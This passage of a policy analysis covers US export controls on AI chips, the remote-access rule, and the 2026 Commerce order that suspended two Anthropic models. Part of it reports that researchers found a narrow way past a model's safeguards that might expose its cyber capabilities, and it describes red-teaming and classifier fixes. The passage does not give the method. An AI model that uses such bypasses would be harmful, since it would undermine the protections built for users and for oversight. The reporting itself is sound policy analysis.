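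The clearest link between earlier information-gathering and the rule is BIS's decision to exempt open weights. In making that exemption, BIS cited NTIA's 2024 report on open-weight models, which Biden's order had required, and adopted its recommendation to keep monitoring the risks.

The 10^26 threshold links monitoring to restriction in a different way. It had triggered reports under Biden's order, and BIS made it the threshold above which exporting weights required a license, as Reuters' anonymous sources had suggested it might. BIS did not credit the order and justified the number separately, arguing that weaker models had already spread. Still, using a threshold that companies and lawyers already understood must have made the control easier to write. The reuse shows that a reporting rule can supply definitions for a later restriction, but not that the reports themselves made a restriction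 more likely.

For chips, restriction came first. BIS had limited sales to China since October 2022, and in December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips. It called the diffusion rule "a logical extension" of these measures. The earlier controls aimed to keep even small numbers of chips from foreign militaries, while the new rule dealt with large numbers of chips going almost anywhere. BIS's concern about foreign subsidiaries suggests that it widened the controls because buyers were getting around the existing limits, which is a simpler explanation than any reporting program.

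### The arguments for and against the rule

BIS justified the rule mainly by the risk of diversion, in which a legal export ends up with a forbidden user. Chinese companies could get around a rule aimed at China alone if they could buy chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. A worldwide license requirement let officials examine any suspicious sale, while exceptions exempted most ordinary buyers. BIS also wanted time to understand the risks of each generation of models, and to develop safeguards, before the weights spread. It hoped that publishing limits through 2027 would let companies plan.

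The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agreed with its critics on much about the value of exports. It wrote that US developers might need large clusters abroad to keep their lead, and that foreign companies would find uses for AI that American ones would not. When it announced the rule, it said that AI's full benefits could not be achieved without the participation of allies and partners. BIS and its critics disagreed about how much trade and goodwill the United States should risk to prevent diversion.

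According to the law firm O'Melveny, industry worried that the diffusion rule suppressed innovation, blocked access to world markets and hampered diplomacy with countries in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe. The diplomatic concern is easy to understand, since the partner list put France and Poland under different rules although both belong to the EU single market. After the change of administration, BIS also criticized the rule, calling it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" in a statement quoted by Jenner & Block. That criticism has some merit, because a Polish company that wanted chips could have used the small-order exception, applied for part of the national allocation, sought vetted status or rented from a vetted American operator, and each route had its own limits and paperwork.

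Because BIS never enforced the rule, there was no real test of either side's predictions. The administration that had rejected the worldwide system still cited diversion in November 2026, when it imposed license requirements on five more countries.

### The reversal

The BIS (2025) docket for the rule had 67 public comments by mid-May. On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. As Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported, BIS said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) cites protests from industry and from US partners and allies as background to the decision.

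The diffusion rule's text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for 18 months after what headlines called its rescission. BIS tried at least once to remove some of it. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the bureau sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and that the White House announced its withdrawal on March 13. According to BIS's published plan, that rule would have rescinded "portions" of the diffusion rule and created a more streamlined system.

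Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the May 2025 announcement was itself a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, agencies must send new rules to Congress before they take effect, and Congress can vote to reject them. Commerce replied that it had only begun the process of rescinding the diffusion rule and had told the public how it would use its discretion in the meantime.

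GAO's May 12, 2026 decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, accepted part of that argument. It found that the rescission was still only a plan and the diffusion rule "remains legally in effect". But it concluded that the order not to enforce the rule was final and applied to everyone, so it counted as a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress.

Exporters thus faced a rule that was still law but carried little practical risk, and they also had to remember which older controls still applied. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* notes that in May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that they still needed licenses to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster adds that companies were unsure about parts of the diffusion rule that had only written earlier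 BIS guidance into the regulations.

### What BIS removed and what it kept

BIS formally ended the diffusion rule on November 19, 2026, with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also introduced new controls on renting chips through the cloud. It removed the worldwide license requirement for chips, several of the license exceptions, and entry 4E091, the first US export control written for the weights of advanced AI models. That entry had been in the regulations for 22 months, but BIS stated that it had never enforced the diffusion rule.

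Morrison Foerster identifies two important provisions that survived, one of which is a license exception for manufacturing. It lets private companies outside the arms-embargoed countries receive advanced chips to develop, produce or store such chips, but not to train AI models. BIS's 2025 text requires companies using the exception to record the chips entering and leaving each facility and to update those records at least every six months.

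The other is the worldwide reach of the rule on foreign-made chips. An advanced chip made abroad with certain US technology or equipment is subject to the EAR wherever it is going, though the exporter does not necessarily need a license. Since factories outside the United States, especially in Taiwan, make most advanced chips, the rule lets BIS require licenses for chips going to another country without first extending its authority to cover them.

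## How did renting chips through the cloud become subject to a license?

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced American chip could usually rent one in another country. The chip stayed in a data center in Malaysia, for instance, and the customer used it over the internet. BIS had said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity this way was not subject to the EAR, and it repeated that position in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center could therefore give remote access to customers in countries where shipping the same chips would have required a license.

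The government's first plan to identify foreign cloud customers had nothing to do with AI. The license requirement came almost six years later.

### Identifying foreign cloud customers

On January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities. Foreign hackers had been renting American servers to attack American targets, and investigators struggled to trace them. The order also let Commerce prohibit or set conditions on accounts held by particular foreign people, or by customers in particular places, if they misused cloud services. The order modestly supports the design claim because it combined monitoring with a possible limit from the start. But the limit was meant to stop hacking, and nobody was yet proposing to keep Chinese companies from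 training AI models.

When the Bureau of Industry and Security revised its chip controls in October 2023, officials were worried about customers who rent computing power to develop large AI models, and the bureau asked the public how it should deal with them. There was already public evidence of the problem. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* notes that iFlyTek, a Chinese speech-recognition company on the Entity List, had used cloud services and third parties to rent Nvidia's A100 chips.

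Biden's AI order of the same month gave the customer-identification plan a second purpose. It directed Commerce to make US cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2024, Commerce proposed one rule to carry out both orders. Providers would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, source of payment and internet addresses, and certify their procedures to Commerce every year. They would also have had to report any training run covered by Biden's order within 15 days and hold their foreign resellers to similar standards. The proposal kept the power to block accounts.

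Officials would have learned a good deal from these reports about the customers of American cloud companies. The reports would have been much less useful for finding a Singaporean company that bought its own chips and rented them to Chinese clients, the kind of business that BIS later restricted.

The plan was still a proposal in December 2024, when The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) suggested that Commerce might update it by the end of the year. Trump's regulatory freeze paused the plan in January 2025, and it seems never to have taken effect.

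### Guidance, a license condition and a bill

On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule and published a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. The statement warned exporters that they might need a license to supply a foreign cloud provider if they knew that the provider would train a model for a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the model would serve a military-intelligence purpose or a program for weapons of mass destruction. A cloud provider that already had the chips could also need a license before it started using them for such work.

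The statement explained how existing end-use controls applied to cloud computing, but it did not create new ones. A Chinese company without known military ties could still rent as many chips abroad as it could afford.

In January 2026, BIS made control over remote access a condition of selling chips such as the H200 to China. According to the Federal Register (2026), the recipient must rigorously check its customers' identities so that unauthorized parties cannot use the chips remotely. This limit on remote access was binding, but it applied only to chips that BIS had just made easier to sell.

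The House of Representatives passed a broader measure in the same week. The bill would let BIS regulate foreign persons' use of controlled items through the internet or cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Its supporters wanted to close what many saw as a gap in the bureau's authority. The Senate version also had support from both parties. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists its sponsors as Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons.

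The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies trying to get around the chip controls, and expected the bill to bring stricter identity checks. Cremean agreed that such legislation would probably make it harder for adversaries to develop AI and military equipment, but warned that it would also limit innovation in the United States. The House voted to extend export controls to the cloud without the customer reports that Commerce had proposed two years earlier.

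### How section 744.24 works

BIS released its interim final rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, for AI because an executive order had changed the government's terminology. Its main addition is section 744.24 of the EAR, an end-use control on advanced chips, servers that contain them, and related software and technology.

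The license requirement applies to moving the chip, not directly to renting it out. A supplier needs a license to export a chip, reexport it between foreign countries or transfer it within one if it knows the chip will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to certain customers. Those customers are companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent company, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts as Chinese. BIS decides applications case by case, without a presumption of denial.

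Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness if a person deliberately avoids the facts. A supplier that suspects a new data center will mostly serve Chinese clients therefore cannot protect itself by declining to ask. BIS also requires chip exporters and data centers to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. These checks resemble the ones Commerce proposed in 2024, but companies must now make them to comply with a limit.

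"Significant" means more than 12 million aggregate TPP. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

This limit is low. Running at full speed on 16-bit numbers, 760 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the old reporting proposal. The diffusion rule's exception for small orders would have let a buyer receive more than twice as much computing power in a year. But BIS wanted to limit running advanced models as well as training them, and a company can run a model with far fewer chips than it needed to train it.

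An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's chips across connected sites. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds together "linked data centers", meaning facilities that are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 400 H100s in Norway and another 400 in Sweden:

- Each site alone: 400 × 15,800 = 6,320,000 TPP, which is below the limit.
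- Both sites, if linked: 800 × 15,800 = 12,640,000 TPP, which is above it.

If the sites are not linked, neither one crosses the limit. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. A customer could apparently also rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. This would work poorly for training one very large model, because that requires fast connections between chips, but it could work well for running many copies of a smaller model.

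The control still applies after delivery. If a data center buys chips for European customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, the owner or operator needs a license for the change of use, even if it had no part in the original export.

Data centers that provided this much computing power to Chinese customers before November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Otherwise they must stop or "face future export restrictions". The public comment period ends on January 19, so these companies will probably have to apply before BIS has responded to any objections.

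"Commercial recommender systems", such as software that chooses products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, are exempt because BIS reasoned that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption spares a large and mostly harmless business, but it may be hard to police. The same chips can run a recommender system or train a language model, so an operator that relies on the exemption has to know both how many chips its customer rents and what the customer runs on them.

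### Can BIS do this without a new law?

BIS's authority to write this rule is open to question if Congress thought the bureau needed more power over remote access. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which also let it skip prior notice and comment.

Tying the license to the chip makes the legal case easier. Shipping a chip to Norway is an export whatever the recipient does with it, and BIS has long based license requirements on the recipient's plans. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule substantially narrows BIS's older position on cloud computing but does not, on its face, completely overturn it. But tying the license to the chip also leaves a gap. A company that buys and runs chips in Virginia has not exported them, so the new control does not seem to cover a Chinese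 customer who rents them. The Remote Access Security Act was meant to settle whether export controls cover computing power inside the United States.

BIS has a weaker legal case for chips that were already abroad. Their owners bought them when BIS had published opinions that renting out computing capacity needed no license. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of these earlier arrangements "significant but contestable". BIS may not have to win that argument, since it can threaten to withhold future chips from an operator without proving that past rentals were illegal. That threat may be enough to secure compliance from a company that must keep buying new chips to stay competitive.

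### Five more countries

The rule also restored the license requirements for advanced chips that had applied to many countries before the diffusion rule, and extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS said these five countries presented "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, two posts that Marco Rubio currently holds.

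This requirement does not depend on who will use the chips. A Malaysian company needs a license even if all its customers are Malaysian hospitals. But a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips in any of the five countries without this license if the supplier reports the transaction. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the reports are monthly.

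American companies must therefore report to stay exempt from the license requirement. Companies from other countries cannot get the exemption by reporting. A Singaporean operator, for example, would still need a license if it offered BIS the same reports. The exemption also covers only the five-country requirement, so an American company's data center in Malaysia would still come under section 744.24 if it rented more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese customer.

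Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that Commerce did not explain its evidence country by country. It notes that Singapore is a regional center for technology distribution and that Malaysia and Thailand have complex electronics industries, but that this does not prove their governments tolerate smuggling. The criticism of Commerce's explanation is fair, but BIS alleged a high risk of diversion and did not need to show that any government was complicit. A busy trading center can attract chip diversion even if its officials are honest.

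There is also some public evidence for the choice of region. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how companies such as Megaspeed International, based in Singapore, spent billions of dollars equipping Southeast Asian data centers with Nvidia chips, then rented the computing power to large Chinese technology companies. This helps explain the choice of four of the five countries, but not Brazil.

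### A warning to other governments

BIS announced in the rule that Commerce would be "actively monitoring for countries that tolerate evasion". It listed the consequences that Commerce would consider:

- restrictions on imports from the country;
- new license requirements for advanced chips going there;
- a lower status for the country in the US export control system;
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for foreign persons involved in the evasion.

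This is better evidence for the design claim than anything in the 2023 and 2024 reporting proposals. Officials described the monitoring and the possible restrictions together, before either had happened, in a rule that was about to take effect. The restrictions still depend on what Commerce finds. A government that acts against smugglers may never face them, and officials may be using the warning mainly to persuade governments to act.

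The monthly reports could help with this monitoring by showing where American companies' chips are supposed to be, but they provide less information about other companies' chips. Evasion is also harder to detect when the forbidden activity is a remote connection, because no chip crosses a border for customs officers to inspect. BIS has dealt with this partly by making suppliers and data centers responsible for investigating their customers, who may hide their owners behind several layers of companies.

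Bureaucracy Times questions how much of the diversion problem more licensing can solve, compared with better enforcement of existing controls. A company that smuggles chips from Singapore to China is already breaking the law, so a new license requirement helps mainly by giving officials a chance to stop the chips before they reach Singapore. Most ordinary cloud rentals, by contrast, were legal, so enforcement alone could not have stopped them.

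### Why did BIS act in November 2026?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called section 744.24 "a logical extension" of its existing license requirement for companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS says the rule is designed to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing limits.

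The customer reports proposed in 2024 cannot have caused the restriction, because Commerce seems never to have collected any. The proposal also did not supply the restriction's main definitions, whereas Biden's order had supplied the 10^26 threshold for the diffusion rule. The proposed reports were meant to detect the training of large models, while section 744.24 relies on a measure of the chips a customer can use and on where the customer's parent company is based. BIS took that unit of measurement and the headquarters test from the chip controls. The public comments it requested in 2023 may have influenced the details, but the simplest explanation for the rule is that Chinese companies kept renting chips they could not buy.

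A scandal over Megaspeed may explain the timing. Officials were investigating the company for possible export violations when the rule came out. Johnson cites reports that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, helped arrange $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal, though Bureaucracy Times notes that the rule does not name Megaspeed as its cause.

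The scandal is a less convincing explanation for the rule's contents. Officials probably didn't write 132 pages of technical regulation in a few days, and Wiley Rein describes the rule as "long-awaited". The week before the rule's release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department and others had spent months pressing for action on Megaspeed and chip exports, and that Commerce had stood in the way.

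The announcement supports part of that account. BIS normally drafts chip rules and sends them to other agencies for comment, but it said this one was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told The Wall Street Journal that this wording showed Commerce had resisted the rule until the White House forced the department to publish it. He was drawing a strong conclusion from one sentence, and Bessent was a party to the dispute, but both men describe a disagreement that began before the resignation.

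Huang had also lobbied Trump to keep export controls loose, according to TechSpot, arguing that American companies could push back against Chinese rivals by competing abroad. His departure removed an influential opponent when Commerce would have found further delay hard to defend, so it is plausible that the scandal brought the rule forward. The investigation of Megaspeed may also have strengthened the case for the rule, but it concerned suspected violations of existing controls and so began after the first restrictions on chips.

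## What happened when export controls were applied to two Anthropic models in June 2026?

The Commerce Department restricted the use of two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, five months before BIS restricted the renting of chips. The US government had never before used export controls to cut off foreign access to frontier models. The controls began ten days after President Trump ordered a voluntary program for reviewing such models, and ended 18 days later, when Anthropic promised to give the government more information.

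### A voluntary review that disclaimed licensing

The administration was already examining some models by agreement. According to EY, it announced on May 5, 2026, that several leading developers would give pre-release access to their models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other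 trusted partners received it, and help choose those partners. Trump's order relies on measured capability instead of training compute, which Biden's order had used.

The White House had tried to limit the program's burden on companies. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* reports that Trump declined to sign an earlier version of the order on May 21 because he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. That draft allowed up to 90 days for review, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, and industry representatives had argued that this would slow their releases.

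The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This only stops officials from using that section as their authority for such a requirement. Another clause preserves the powers that agencies already had under other laws, including one that the Commerce Department used on June 12.

### From launch to shutdown in three days

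Anthropic released both models on June 9. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organizations had helped it red-team Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch, and that none of them had found a way to defeat the safeguards broadly.

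At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company, "until further notice", to get a license before exporting the two models to any destination or providing them to any foreign person, "wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, except permanent residents. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the department also threatened criminal charges.

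Two law firms report that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the order, while the company says it took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. HSF Kramer notes that the company later changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality.

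The shutdown also interrupted some of the monitoring. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Lutnick's letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic understood from officials that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, which might let users reach the underlying model's cyber capabilities. The company replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor software flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published on June 30, added that less capable models could find the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including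 its own small model Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to all developers would halt nearly every new frontier release.

If the tests were complete, this is a strong reply, because withdrawing Fable 5 would have denied attackers very little. But Anthropic had a large commercial interest in the answer, and its tests covered only what the report had found. Its first statement also did not mention the exploit code. By late June, officials had published no account of the risk that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a cybersecurity researcher who argued that Anthropic had itself supplied the legal case by describing its models as dangerous.

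### Who alerted the government?

Researchers at Amazon had found the bypass. Anthropic writes that the order came after the government learned of their report, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, would neither confirm nor deny this when a House committee questioned him in July, but said, "It wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI, not BIS, made such assessments.

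These accounts are compatible, since Amazon's report could have prompted the government's evaluation. They still suggest that another company triggered the controls, rather than the voluntary review. The framework in Trump's order did not exist yet, because agencies had until August 1 to design it. Government testers had examined Fable 5 under earlier arrangements, and Anthropic had then launched it, apparently without objection.

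The earlier testing may have contributed less directly, by showing officials what the underlying model could do and so giving them more reason to worry about a bypass. No public evidence shows that it did. Anthropic could not have avoided the order by refusing to let the government test Fable 5, because Amazon or anyone else could look for weaknesses once the model was public.

Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it tried to keep the Pentagon from using them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In March, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, wrote that he couldn't tell whether the June order was aimed at Anthropic specifically or reflected extreme concern about national security. This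 history makes the suspicion reasonable, but the government also intervened in the release of an OpenAI model later in June, which suggests that Anthropic was not its only concern.

### A letter to one company

Lutnick imposed the license requirement through an "is informed" letter, so BIS published no rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about particular customers. The letters often precede broader public restrictions. The order to Anthropic was unprecedented in its breadth because it covered foreign nationals everywhere, for any use of the models.

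Lutnick gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in countries such as China and Russia.

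The second ground fits the order poorly. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports about the models' abilities give some factual support to a concern about foreign military intelligence. But a risk involving a few countries doesn't obviously justify requiring an export license for a lawyer in Toronto.

Kessler told the House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to. The departments that review license applications have no formal say over an "is informed" letter.

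Two Republican and two Democratic members of the House had already questioned the process on June 18. In the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that, in their reading, section 4817 requires before the department controls an emerging technology. This objection is stronger than a general complaint about the lack of public comment because it rests on the export-control statute itself. The lawmakers also asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

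### Is using a hosted model an export?

Fable 5 is a hosted model, which means it runs on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control. Users send prompts over the internet and receive answers, but the weights never leave those computers. Commerce still treated access to the model as a "release" of it, the legal term for what happens in a deemed export.

BIS had taken the opposite view in its advisory opinions on cloud computing, for cases where the provider did not transfer technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who chats with Fable 5 learns little about how it works. Mayer Brown also takes the pending Remote Access Security Act as a sign that BIS lacked this power.

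Commerce could answer that repeated access gives away much of a model's value through distillation, in which a developer collects many of the model's answers and trains another model on them. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this to its models. The essay in the Harvard Law Review responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes recover a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs. The EAR still exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export, so the possibility of laborious copying does not seem to be enough to make access to a model a deemed export.

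The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that the model's individual answers are the controlled technology. The law defines technology to include information needed to develop, produce or use certain items. If a foreign user asked for help with a controlled item and the model supplied that information, the provider would clearly have released something. This theory could support an order restricting specified kinds of output. It does not fit Lutnick's letter well, because he restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled items that their answers would help someone make.

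On balance, the case against Commerce is stronger for ordinary users than for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because giving someone the weights probably does release the technology.

Commerce might have had a stronger legal basis if it had first classified the models on the Commerce Control List. The Harvard Law Review essay considers this route unlikely because BIS had announced the end of the diffusion rule, which created an entry for model weights. That entry was still in the regulations in June 2026, but it did not limit online use, so it would not have justified cutting off Fable 5's users. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary classification with technical thresholds, so other developers would at least know what concerns the government. In November, BIS avoided the problem by basing its cloud control on the chip.

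Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23 in federal court in Washington. Legion relied on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers in Canada. It asked a judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion accuses the government of exceeding its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws. That claim matters because Congress has largely exempted export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review. Legion also raised an argument about the free flow of information.

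No court seems to have ruled on whether hosted access is an export. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued to stop them, which may have left a judge with little to decide.

### What Anthropic gave in return

The government first restored access to Mythos 5, the less protected model, while Fable 5 stayed offline. In a second letter, on June 26, Lutnick ended the license requirement for providing Mythos 5 to a list of approved US organizations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, notes that the exemption also covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as writing that talks with the company had "yielded significant progress".

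On June 30, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available again the next day. In exchange, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, the company agreed to watch for security risks and deal with them, contribute to standards for later models, and alert officials to malicious activity. Anthropic's own list of commitments is more detailed:

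- It will give government partners early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.
- It will quickly notify the government of significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
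- It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for testing frontier models.

Anthropic says the list combines existing work with new proposals, so it's hard to tell how much the government gained. The company also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. But it blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. By Anthropic's account, CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI held that view of the old safeguards on June 12, Commerce's abrupt action is harder to understand.

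Commerce imposed a binding limit and then lifted it in the settlement in return for monitoring, the reverse of the order companies had feared in 2024. The limit gave the government leverage because Anthropic was losing business every day that its newest models were offline. BIS had made a similar exchange in January, when it eased sales of H200 chips to China and demanded more information from applicants. Unlike Anthropic after the settlement, those exporters still needed licenses.

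The government had tested Fable 5 before restricting it. If that testing counts as monitoring, the June events fit the claimed sequence from monitoring to restriction, but information from Amazon appears to have triggered the order.

Anthropic's published commitments do not require it to wait for approval before releasing a model, but Lutnick said officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Such approval is close to the preclearance that Trump's order had disclaimed four weeks earlier. Commerce could also send another letter as quickly as it sent the first, which may explain the title of the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

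### How voluntary is the review?

OpenAI's next release followed the pattern of the new framework before agencies had finished designing it. According to press reports that HSF Kramer summarizes, the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved organizations while officials examined security concerns. Mayer Brown quotes a June 26 announcement in which a developer, evidently OpenAI, said it had shown the government its models' capabilities and would begin with "a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request. The company called this a short-term step and expected a wider release within weeks.

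OpenAI received a request rather than an order, but Fable 5 was offline at the time, so any developer in OpenAI's position would have had a strong reason to agree.

In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler, the head of BIS, whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in Trump's order. His answer is good evidence that, by July, he saw export controls as a way to enforce participation in the voluntary review. It is much weaker evidence that officials had planned this when Trump signed the order, because Kessler spoke after the Anthropic episode had shown what effect a letter could have.

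His answer also does not fully address developers' incentive to cooperate with the government. Anthropic had cooperated with government testing before launch and still lost access to its market for 18 days. HSF Kramer thinks that cooperating afterwards probably served the company better than a lawsuit would have, but the episode gives developers little assurance that sharing a model early will protect them from a restriction.

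In late June, HSF Kramer noted that officials had not published the review's procedures, standards or definitions. The benchmark is classified, so a developer may have to ask the government whether its model is covered. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that the review could miss important risks if a major developer declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or 30 days was too short. Participants may have to answer detailed questions about a model's architecture and training data, and hackers could target the collected answers.

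### Three bills that would join testing to a power to block

Members of Congress have since proposed giving the government explicit power over dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals. All three would establish a regulator within the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of frontier models, and allow the government to block models it found dangerous. None had become law by December 4.

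- **FRONTIER Act.** Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill would give the government a power to block models but would not set binding federal safety standards.
- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would make developers obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. Despite its name, it would therefore create a binding limit as well as a monitoring program.
- **SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft, which has one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government limit how quickly capabilities grow.

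These bills go further than the 2024 reporting proposal, which gave the government no power to stop a release. If one passed, it would be strong evidence for the design claim, because lawmakers would have written the evaluation and the power to block a release into the same statute. The bills would also apply to releases within the United States, so officials would not have to argue that an American company exports a model whenever a foreigner uses it. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and until Congress passes a law, Commerce can still use the "is informed" letter.

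## In which other cases did reporting come before restriction?

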